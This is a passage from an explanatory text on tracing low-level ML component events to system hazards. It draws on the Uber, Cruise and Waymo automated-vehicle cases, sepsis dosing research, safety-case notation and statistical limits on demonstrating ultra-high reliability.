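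EASA wants the effort to be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. For instance, a tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output. The principle is reasonable, but a team has to judge the risk before doing much of the analysis, and if it classes its component as low-risk, it will do less of the work that could show the classification was wrong.

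## Accidents, recalls and a clinical case

The procedures in the previous section depend on somebody noticing a component's behaviour and telling the people who know how that behaviour could affect the whole system. Accident reports and recall filings show what can happen when nobody does this. In the two accidents described here, the cars did what their designers had built them to do, but it was wrong for the situation. Investigators found no broken sensor or crashed program.

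### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at a point with no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 72 km/h, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

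Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. When the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It gave no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
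| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The low-level event is the repeated change in the woman's classification. A wrong classification need not have been fatal, since a car should avoid bicycles too, and the system tracked her until the crash. The problem was that after each change, the prediction software ignored her earlier positions. It therefore treated one person crossing the road as a series of new objects, each apparently standing still or travelling along the next lane.

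At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept the same classification long enough to use a few of her earlier positions, but it still predicted that she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. The designers had also not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. It could have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's speed, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

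The braking rules made the effects of the late prediction worse. The car could brake at up to 7 m/s², and could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. A simple calculation from these limits gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres, so the car had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact to stop in time. The sensors had detected the woman about 3.5 seconds before that point, but the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back the brakes for a second, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The car was designed not to brake hard just to soften a crash it couldn't prevent, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

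A requirement to detect pedestrians would have been too general to prevent this. Uber needed a requirement on prediction, for example that the software shall use an object's past movement to predict its path even when its class changes. It also needed a requirement to brake hard when a collision is unavoidable. After the crash, Uber changed the software to do both. It also added crossing the road midblock to the goals the software could consider for pedestrians, and removed the one-second delay.

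Uber then simulated the crash with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. But the new software also recognised her as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, so the simulation can't show whether keeping her tracking history would have been enough to avoid her if her classification had kept changing.

The NTSB considered pedestrians crossing midblock a risk that Uber should have anticipated. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met such pedestrians, and operator training covered them. The triggering condition was therefore known, but its effect may not have been. The NTSB does not report whether anyone at Uber had worked out how a change in a pedestrian's classification would affect the predicted path.

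Uber relied on the operator as a barrier against crashes. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of this one. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, although the simulations assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

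Tracing the class changes up to the hazard might therefore not have saved her. The team might have listed "operator brakes" as the barrier and changed nothing. Tracing would have helped only if somebody had then asked how well a lone operator watches a road where very little happens.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, throwing her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

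Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a subsystem that detects collisions and chooses the car's response based on factors such as the impact's location and apparent severity. In this case, the subsystem classified the collision as the pedestrian hitting the side of the car, for which the response was to pull over out of traffic. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. Cruise later added that a map error had contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

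In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, pieces together a more detailed timeline from the published investigation. He explains that the car's body hid much of the pedestrian from its laser sensors just before the impact, which contributed to the wrong diagnosis. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected her legs after the collision but neither classified nor tracked them.

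The car stopped dragging her because her body was resisting its movement, which made one wheel spin, and the software treated this as a fault in the car's motion. The stop did not depend on recognising a person. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. A design review that considered only intended barriers would have missed this one, and nobody could have relied on it.

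Cruise and Koopman draw different requirements from the same path. Cruise updated the collision-detection subsystem and reported that a car with the new software would have stayed where it was in these circumstances. Koopman wants the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, to be unambiguous before the car moves. He also thinks a short wait for a remote assistant is justified after a collision. Koopman's requirement is closer to the hazard and probably better, because it would still protect a pedestrian if the software misjudged a collision in some new way, whereas Cruise's update addresses the misjudgement that occurred.

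The drawback is that a car that waits after every bump will sometimes block a road. Cruise had already been criticized for stranded taxis that held up traffic, and Koopman suspects that the criticism influenced the decision to pull over so quickly. The original rule reduced one hazard, a stationary car in traffic, but increased another that the designers had not adequately guarded against.

### Could Cruise have foreseen it?

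The parties also disagree about the first impact. Cruise says the taxi "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. Cruise had hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes, and according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident.

Koopman uses Exponent's details to argue otherwise. At 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't consider that two other road users might collide. Koopman also argues that the taxi could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. That is plausible, since stopping from 30 km/h in the 6.6 metres available requires a deceleration of about 5 m/s², or somewhat more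 after allowing for a delay in the brakes.

Part of this disagreement is about what standard to hold the taxi to. Few human drivers could react in under a second, so the taxi may have done no worse than a person up to that point. But companies that advertise faster reactions than a human's invite a stricter comparison. The second movement leaves much less room for disagreement, because Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

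Cruise staff discussing the accident called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic". The exact sequence, in which a second car threw somebody across a lane, is hard to imagine in advance. But an analyst could have identified the hazard, "the car moves while a person is underneath it", without imagining that sequence, by asking when the command to pull over would be unsafe. The hazard could follow from any collision with a pedestrian, whoever caused it.

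Stanford CIS (2024), a university centre on law and technology, points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its published analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman recommends assuming that the reports present the most favourable picture possible. His own conclusions rest on those reports, so an omission could mislead him as well.

News of the dragging also took hours to reach the people who needed it. Remote assistants working for a contractor in Arizona connected to the car while it was still moving. Cruise's response team first labelled the crash as minor and did not clearly mention the dragging in its messages until 3:45 the next morning, about six hours after the crash. The company kept its driverless cars on the road. Its chief executive called the event an "edge case", and Cruise did not finish estimating how often it could happen again until three weeks later.

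### Waymo's recalls, 2024 to 2026

Companies write their own recall filings, which are shorter than accident reports. The filings are useful here because they sometimes describe a path to a hazard that has not yet injured anyone. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, describes three such paths in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), about school buses, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), about floods, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), about freeway construction. The requirements in this table are inferred from the defects and repairs Waymo describes.

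| Case | Low-level event | Path to the hazard | Missing requirement | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | The software wrongly decides that the car is in the way of a bus or another priority vehicle | A rule about not impeding such vehicles makes the car drive on while the bus still has its stop arm out | Waiting for the bus comes before getting out of the way | New software |
| Flooded roads | The software detects water that may be too deep | The car slows down but doesn't stop, and may lose control | Stop before water that may be impassable | At first, no driving at times and places with a higher risk of floods on faster roads |
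| Freeway construction | The software fails to recognise the zone, or gives priority to avoiding something else | The car drives into the zone at speed | Recognise the zone, put it first, and slow down when unsure | New software and more help from remote staff |

The school bus case shows how a change in one component can make an old rule dangerous. The rule about not impeding priority vehicles had been in the software for some time, and was sensible by itself. In August 2025, Waymo released a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software began to treat a car waiting behind a bus as being in the way. Waymo doesn't state whether the new method was machine-learned, but the problem would be the same if retraining had caused it. If a link had recorded which rules used the predictions, the prediction team would have known what to retest.

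Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and detected the first known event through its monitoring on 22 September, before any police citation. Engineers found the cause in October, and all the affected cars had the new software by 17 November. By then Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

The engineers were investigating an *increase* in cases of cars passing school buses, which suggests that some cases came before the August release and had other causes. If so, the repair removed one cause of the hazard and left others. Consistent with this, NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, as The Machine Record reports in *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its...* According to the regulator, most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025.

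The count can't show that the repair failed, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the repair was almost a year long. Even if the repair had cut the rate of incidents by 80%, slightly more than half of them would still have come afterwards. But cars kept passing stopped school buses after the repair, so Waymo could not treat the hazard as closed just because it had repaired one cause.

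In the flood case, on 20 April 2026, an empty taxi detected potentially impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. The weakness was in the response, so a better detector would not have helped. Waymo began its first repair the same day, narrowing the operational design domain with weather controls and map changes. As with keeping the drone out of heavy rain, this works only if the company can tell where floods are likely, which is harder in a sudden storm.

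The construction case is harder to follow because Waymo gives its cause as wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone. A team would fix wrong priorities by changing the planner, and a recognition failure by changing the detector. In April 2026, six taxis in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to deal with closures. On 18 May, the same hazard arose when seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

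An earlier filing, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), is even vaguer. It covers 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. Waymo attributes them to how the software detected the object or how it responded, and reports nothing in the form's field for the cause. The company says it had identified the weakness before NHTSA asked about it. The collisions were therefore foreseeable, since Waymo was working on the problem when some of them happened.

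California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo described the two recalls, which covered closed lanes and junctions where people direct traffic, as standard steps in its approach to safety, and said nobody had reported a collision or injury in connection with the closed lanes. That is a weak answer to the regulator's concern, because a car travelling at speed among road workers is a hazard even if it hits nobody.

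### From one path to a rate

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a low-level event can lead to harm. The Tempe crash showed that a change in an object's classification from "vehicle" to "bicycle" can matter, which an engineer might previously have doubted.

The same case provides very little evidence about how often such crashes happen. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, with one fatal crash. If every trip had carried the same risk, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere between one in 9,000 trips and one in two million. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because people study this route only because the crash happened there. A proper estimate would require data on how many pedestrians crossed in front of the cars, how often the system changed its classification of them, and how often the operator or luck prevented a collision.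 The investigators had no reason to collect most of this.

Cruise used past driving data and simulation to estimate that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is once every 0.5 to 5 million hours. The lane-keeping car in an earlier section had a limit of one lane departure in 100 million hours, which is 20 to 200 times stricter. The hazards differ, but the comparison shows why calling a risk "extremely rare" cannot settle whether it is acceptable. The tenfold range also suggests that Cruise knew little about these events, even after three weeks of work.

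The 12 school bus citations should also be compared with how often the recalled cars met a stopped school bus, a number Waymo's filing omits. Comparing them with the 3,067 cars in the recall makes them look rare. When the company announced the recall, its chief safety officer said that Waymo's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, as quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A good overall record doesn't rule out a particular situation in which the car behaves worse than a person would, and children near a bus are exposed to that situation every school day.

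A case report also cannot show that tracing would have prevented the harm, because investigators who know the outcome can follow the path backwards, and every step then looks obvious. A team at Uber working forwards would have faced thousands of odd classifications, most of them harmless. To find out whether tracing helps, researchers would have to compare projects that used it with similar ones that did not, or at least count the dangerous paths a team found before an accident revealed them, and none of these reports includes such a comparison or count.

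### A dose that jumps

Research on sepsis treatment gives an example of linking a low-level event to a hazard before any patient was at risk. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors treat the low pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, used reinforcement learning on hospital records to train a system that recommends doses of both. Its reward depended on whether patients survived.

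Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) examined a related system in *Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment*. They started with the clinical workflow, including the doctors who would receive the recommendations, and analysed what could go wrong. One hazard was a sudden large change in the vasopressor dose. Doctors normally change the dose gradually, because an abrupt rise can push blood pressure too high and an abrupt cut can let it collapse.

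The low-level event behind this hazard is easy to miss in an average score. Some learned policies choose a dose based only on the patient's current state, ignoring the dose the patient is already receiving. Each recommendation, seen in isolation, might look reasonable to a doctor. The danger is visible only across successive recommendations, much as the danger in Tempe was visible only across a series of classifications.

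Jia and colleagues turned the hazard into a safety requirement that limits sudden changes, and changed the model's design to meet it. They then evaluated the new policy against the requirement and used the results in a safety case. At Cruise, engineers wrote the equivalent restriction on the pull-over only after somebody had been hurt.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied a similar approach to the AI Clinician itself in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. With clinical experts, they defined four kinds of hazardous treatment decision and looked for them in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous recommendations than the doctors for three of the four kinds, and the difference for the fourth was not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the reward to penalise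 such decisions and retrained the system, which became safer by their measure without losing estimated performance.

The evidence comes from old records, so no patient received the recommended doses. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor whose decision looks hazardous in the database may have had a good reason that nobody recorded. Because they trained the new system to avoid the same four scenarios that they used to judge it, the improvement shows that the requirement worked as written, but not that the list of hazards was complete.

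The requirement limiting sudden dose changes could create a hazard. If a patient's blood pressure collapses within minutes, a doctor may need to raise the dose quickly, and a system that always recommends small steps would recommend too small an increase. The requirement therefore needs an exception for emergencies, and clinicians have to help decide when the exception applies.

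## How traced events support or undermine the overall safety claim

The sepsis researchers used their test results in a safety case, where a rule about doses could support only a small part of the argument. For the stop-sign car, the argument that the whole system is acceptably safe might rest on four premises:

1. Hazards: the team has identified the ways in which the car could endanger people.
2. Requirements: if the car meets its safety requirements, the risk from each hazard stays acceptable.
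3. Components: each component meets its share of those requirements, and the shares together are enough.
4. Extra behaviour: the finished car does nothing else that would make the risk unacceptable.

Deriving requirements down from system hazards supports the premise about requirements and explains why the components' shares are enough. Tests must then show that each component meets its share. The premise about extra behaviour depends on tracing low-level events up to hazards, because nobody can work out what a network has learned by starting from a hazard.

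An upward trace can also show that the other premises are false. For example, when the car stopped with its rear half on a railway crossing, the trace showed that the list of hazards was incomplete. One event with an open path to a hazard can be enough to invalidate the safety argument, even if a hundred events that proved harmless have added a little support.

### Writing the argument down

Engineers often draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of symbols. A goal is a claim, a strategy describes how to divide it into smaller claims, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Other symbols mark the context in which a claim holds, the assumptions behind it and the justification for a choice. Engineers keep dividing claims until evidence can support each remaining one directly.

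AMLAS, the York method for assuring ML components, supplies ready-made GSN patterns. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply them to the stop-sign detector whose figures appeared earlier (95% of frames within 80 metres, and a model score of at least 0.90). In the first stage, the engineers decide which safety requirements belong to the detector, without mentioning any technology. In the second, they translate these into requirements on the learned model. In words, and without some intermediate steps, the argument looks like this:

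- Goal G1.1: the detector satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment.
  - Context: descriptions of the car, its surroundings and the detector.
  - Assumption A1.1: the vehicle's safety process has identified the right requirements for the detector.
  - Goal G2.3: the requirements on the model are a valid development of those on the detector.
    - Solution: results of expert reviews or simulations.
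  - Goal G2.2: the model satisfies the requirements on it.
    - Goal G2.4: it performs well enough (a score of at least 0.90).
    - Goal G2.5: it keeps that score across the listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage.

Separating G2.3 from G2.2 is useful because a model can pass every test of a badly chosen requirement. Engineers can check G2.3 in simulation before they have trained the real model. They build a simulated car whose component obeys the model requirements and watch whether it drives safely.

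G2.5 could mean that the model must keep its score in every combination of the listed features, or only as each feature varies by itself. The first reading covers 1,728 combinations, because the published list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of the other features.

A1.1 is an assumption because the vehicle's requirements fall outside the scope of AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues say the safety case for the whole vehicle should contain a full argument for it. They also want developers to analyse the model's outputs for new failure modes, report these to the vehicle's safety engineers and write requirements against any hazardous emergent behaviour. However, none of the published patterns includes a separate claim that developers have searched hard enough for such behaviour.

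### Why meeting the lower requirements is enough

G2.3 needs a satisfaction argument, which here has to include facts about the road and the rest of the car. Suppose the car approaches at 50 km/h and its camera takes 30 frames per second:

1. The car takes about 2.2 seconds to get from 80 metres to 50 metres from the sign, which gives the detector 65 frames.
2. The detector finds the sign in 95% of frames.
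3. The planner accepts a sign after five detections.
4. The misses are scattered, so no approach consists almost entirely of misses.
5. The planner therefore knows about the sign by 50 metres, and the car needs only 46 metres to stop.

Only the second step is a requirement on the detector. The others concern the car's speed, its camera, its planner, its brakes and the pattern of errors. Without the fourth step, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the misses could all fall on the same few signs. Once the steps are written out, engineers can compare each new event with them.

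### The innocuity property

An effort to simplify approval in aviation led to an explicit claim about extra behaviour. It began with a workshop that the FAA sponsored in 2015. The resulting "Overarching Properties", which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains in detail, are three properties that together should justify approving a product:

- Intent: the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete.
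- Correctness: the product does what the record describes, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact.

An unacceptable impact is one that compromises the safety assessment. Holloway gives two reasons for including innocuity. Developers may reuse an item that contains functions they don't need, and derived requirements may introduce dangers that the safety engineers haven't seen. He acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient.

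In reused software, an engineer can often find an unneeded function and switch it off. A neural network may have no separate part to remove, because the weights that make a detector respond to street corners may also help it recognise signs. For a network, it makes more sense to ask whether any unrequired behaviour has an unacceptable impact.

Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, report a case study of a neural network that estimates the health of an aircraft battery. Its developers established innocuity but couldn't fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they couldn't show that their data were representative. Ruling out unwanted behaviour is usually harder than demonstrating intent or correctness, but a wrong estimate can presumably do little damage in that aircraft. Innocuity would be harder to establish for a stop-sign detector, because it affects the brakes.

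The tool in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) can check that the claims of intent, correctness and innocuity in such an argument all support the top-level claim. It would catch a missing innocuity claim, but a person still has to judge whether the evidence for that claim is good.

In the definition of correctness, foreseeable conditions include "all known normal and abnormal conditions". The word "known" means that developers need not account for conditions that neither they nor the regulators are aware of. Holloway warns against using the word to dismiss improbable conditions, and thinks history shows that underestimating the range of conditions is more dangerous than overestimating it. Because the definition depends on what is known, an unchanged product can lose its claim to correctness when somebody discovers a new condition.

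### Recording reasons for doubt

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt part of a safety argument. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, mention explicit treatment of defeaters as a feature of Assurance 2.0, a recent approach to safety cases. Defeaters can attack an argument in different places:

| What the defeater attacks | Example for the stop-sign car |
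|---|---|
| The claim | The car drove past a stop sign |
| The evidence | The developers had already seen the verification images |
| The step from evidence to claim | A detection rate averaged over frames doesn't rule out missing a whole approach |

The last kind of defeater is the easiest to overlook, because the evidence is sound and the claim may be true. After answering a defeater, a team should keep both the defeater and the answer on file, since a later design change may make the answer wrong.

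### One event, followed through the argument

In the sunset event traced earlier, the car stopped only because its map contained the sign that the detector had missed. Suppose the team then tests 200 more approaches in low sun. On 194 of them the detector finds the sign in 98% of frames, and on the other six it never finds it. (These figures are invented.)

Across all 200 approaches, the detector found the sign in 0.97 × 0.98 = 95.1% of frames, so it meets its allocated requirement even in low sun. Suppose the model's score also stays above 0.90.

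| Part of the argument | After the event |
|---|---|
| G2.4 and G2.5, the model performs well and copes with glare | Still true as written |
| G2.3, the model requirements reflect those on the detector | Still true as written, because both use averages |
| G1.1, the detector meets its allocated requirements | Still true as written |
| A1.1, those requirements are the right ones | False |
| Vehicle claim, the car stops at stop signs | In doubt, because it now depends on the map in low sun |

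The event undermines at least one claim in the vehicle's safety case but none in the ML team's. If the company had asked only the ML team to check its claims against the event, nobody would have reopened either safety case.

The vehicle's engineers have to reopen the allocated requirement and add a limit on signs missed over a whole approach, such as no more than one in 1,000 in each listed lighting condition. The ML team then has to revise the model requirements, data and tests. Someone should also look for other requirements that average over frames, such as those for traffic lights, because they may have the same gap.

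The team could restore the vehicle claim by retraining the detector. To show with 95% confidence that the retrained detector misses fewer than one sign in 1,000 in low sun, the team would need about 3,000 independent low-sun approaches without a complete miss. At the earlier illustrative rate of two such approaches per 1,000 miles, collecting them through ordinary driving would take 1.5 million miles, so the team would have to seek out westbound roads at sunset. The team would also have to repeat its other tests.

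Alternatively, the team could adopt the earlier rule that the car slows in low sun at any junction that nobody has surveyed recently. Conventional software can calculate the sun's position from the time, the car's location and its heading, so the rule wouldn't depend on the detector recognising glare. The safety case would need new claims about that calculation, the survey dates and the lower speed. It would no longer need the detector to be reliable in low sun at those junctions, but it would still need the map to be reliable at recently surveyed ones.

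### Thresholds that watch the claims

The argument also has to stay true after the car goes on sale. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators to check this. Each indicator ties a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt. An ordinary performance figure, such as average detection rate, can get worse without contradicting any particular claim.

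To monitor the new limit on missed approaches, the car could check whether its detector reported each sign on the map as it drove past. If the fleet made 10,000 such approaches a week and the average miss rate were exactly one in 1,000, the company would expect 10 misses a week, but chance would produce 16 or more in about 5% of weeks.

| Weekly misses that trigger an investigation | False alarms if the true rate is at the limit | Chance of noticing within a week that the rate has doubled |
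|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 2.5 a year | 84% |
| 20 | About one every five or six years | 53% |

The lower trigger seems better here, because an unnecessary investigation does much less harm than a missed sign. A team with hundreds of indicators might disagree, since it would face false alarms every day.

If a sign is missing from both the detector's output and the map, the car drives through the junction and this indicator can't detect the miss. The company would need another source to find these misses, such as police citations, which revealed some of Waymo's school bus violations.

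Interventions are difficult to count for another reason. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a safety monitor brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome doesn't show that the braking was necessary. Establishing that requires reconstructing what the car would have done, using data recorded before the braking and a model of how other road users would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad also find that logs recording failures without distinguishing false alarms from misses can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic, even when assessors try to use the logs cautiously.

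Paterson and colleagues distinguish between checking whether a running component meets its requirements and checking whether those requirements are still suitable. A decision-support tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, which is in clinical use and undergoing trials, shows why both are needed. Deployment revealed a hazardous condition in which the tool correctly classified a sample as positive but marked too little of the tissue. A measure of correct classifications would have counted this as a success. The discovery led the team to return to the first stage of AMLAS and re-evaluate its original hazard analysis.

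### What complete tracing leaves out

A team that has traced every event it knows about and has a good answer to each can claim that no known event has an unacceptable path to a hazard. But the premise about extra behaviour also covers events that nobody has seen, and the team can't infer how many of those there are from how carefully it handled the known ones.

Testing can put a limit on the combined rate of known and unknown failures, but only a loose one. The lane-keeping car's limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would take about 300 million failure-free hours to demonstrate, as calculated earlier. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ during a 10-hour mission. Its average time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so the expected time to see even one failure is:

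| Copies on test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a critical system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a target much weaker than 10⁻⁹ would be hard to defend.

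They also calculate what somebody who knows nothing else about a system can infer from its failure-free record. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s), so the system has a 50% chance of surviving another t hours. If the lane-keeping car has driven 10,000 hours without leaving its lane, this formula gives it a 0.01% chance of staying in its lane for another 100 million hours.

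Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures appear first. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the estimated time between failures by a factor of only 3.7. Their calculation assumes that repairs work, but a bad repair can make a program worse by an unknown amount, and so can retraining a network.

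A good development process also provides only limited evidence. If a company's method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and nothing else is known, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will succeed. That probability is far too low to support a claim of one failure in 100 million hours.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper and conclude that its message still holds. Faster computers allow far more simulated testing, but the remaining doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are correct. They add that they never proposed a fixed limit for all software, since what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available.

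### Getting help from the architecture

The usual reply is that no single component has to achieve 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Salako and Muhammad describe a car in which one channel drives, a second checks its decisions, and a third brings the car to a safe state if the check fails. If the driving channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the checker misses one in 10,000 of those failures, the car reaches 10⁻⁸. The team could test the driving channel's rate in about 30,000 failure-free hours.

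The checker's figure is hard to demonstrate because it applies only when the driving channel has already failed. To demonstrate it directly, the team would need to observe the checker catching about 30,000 real failures in a row. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that would take 300 million hours, the same as testing the whole car. Testing the checker on ordinary driving couldn't replace this because, as Littlewood and Strigini stress, an input that is difficult for one channel is often difficult for the other.

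Architecture therefore helps only as far as engineers have some other reason to trust the checker. They can test it on thousands of failures injected into the driving channel, if those failures resemble real ones. They can also keep the checker simple enough to verify by conventional methods. If there is a 99% chance that it contains no relevant fault, the combined failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour, provided that the remaining doubt about the checker is unrelated to how often the driving channel fails. This rate is a hundred times lower than that of the driving channel alone, but still a hundred times higher than the target.

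### Conservative statistical claims

Statisticians can combine test results with earlier evidence, but they must not assume more than that evidence supports. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for only a few beliefs, such as "I am 90% confident that this car meets its design goal". They then calculate the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs.

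In the example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, who had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, but the claim to support is only that the car is as safe as human drivers. In the worst case, the car either only just meets its goal or is slightly less safe than a human driver.

- Before the test, the odds in favour of the goal are 9 to 1.
- A car that meets the goal has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality, and one no better than a human has a 47% chance.
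- Driving that far without a fatality therefore multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.47, or about 2.1, which makes them 19 to 1. That is 95% confidence.

The classical method needs 275 million miles for the same claim, and an assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the goal needs 476 million miles. If the lane-keeping car's goal were also 100 times stricter than its limit, the strong belief would reduce the 300 million hours it needs to about 75 million. Driving that long would still take 10,000 cars more than ten months of continuous operation.

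A driving record is weaker evidence of safety once the software changes. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs another 170 million, which is more than the old version drove, because the assessor has no direct belief that the new version meets the goal. Good records of what retraining changed, and which hazards those changes could affect, can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed.

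*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) treats a move to a new operating domain in the same way. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new domain, adding 1,000 from the old one raises confidence from 84% to about 90%. Further scenarios from the old domain add very little, because the prior beliefs limit how much confidence they can add.

### Restricted use and gradual expansion

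Regulators can decide about a product in stages rather than for its whole lifetime at once. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that approving a new aircraft type requires enough confidence only in the few aircraft flying in, say, the first six months. If those aircraft operate without failure, their record supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months.

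Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows how fast such a fleet could grow. Suppose the lane-keeping car has a million failure-free hours of testing, and 100 customers each drive it for two hours a day. They will drive about 36,000 hours in six months, and the chance that none of the cars leaves its lane is 96.5%. If none does and the company then doubles the fleet, the chance for the next six months is 93%. If the company instead expands the fleet to 10,000 cars, the chance is 22%.

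Some people will object that this amounts to experimenting on the public, and it's true that pedestrians near the first 100 cars never agreed to take part. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a system might start with a less strict target, and say society would then be making a political decision about acceptable risk. That seems more honest than claiming 10⁻⁸ on evidence that can't support it.

Monitoring makes gradual expansion safer if it measures events that come before the harm. The lane-keeping company could count how often its cars stray 0.66 metres from the lane centre, instead of waiting for one to leave its lane. It can use those counts to estimate departures only while the relation between the two stays stable. A new kind of failure that takes a car straight off the road would not show up in the counts beforehand.

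### Looking for evidence that the system is safe

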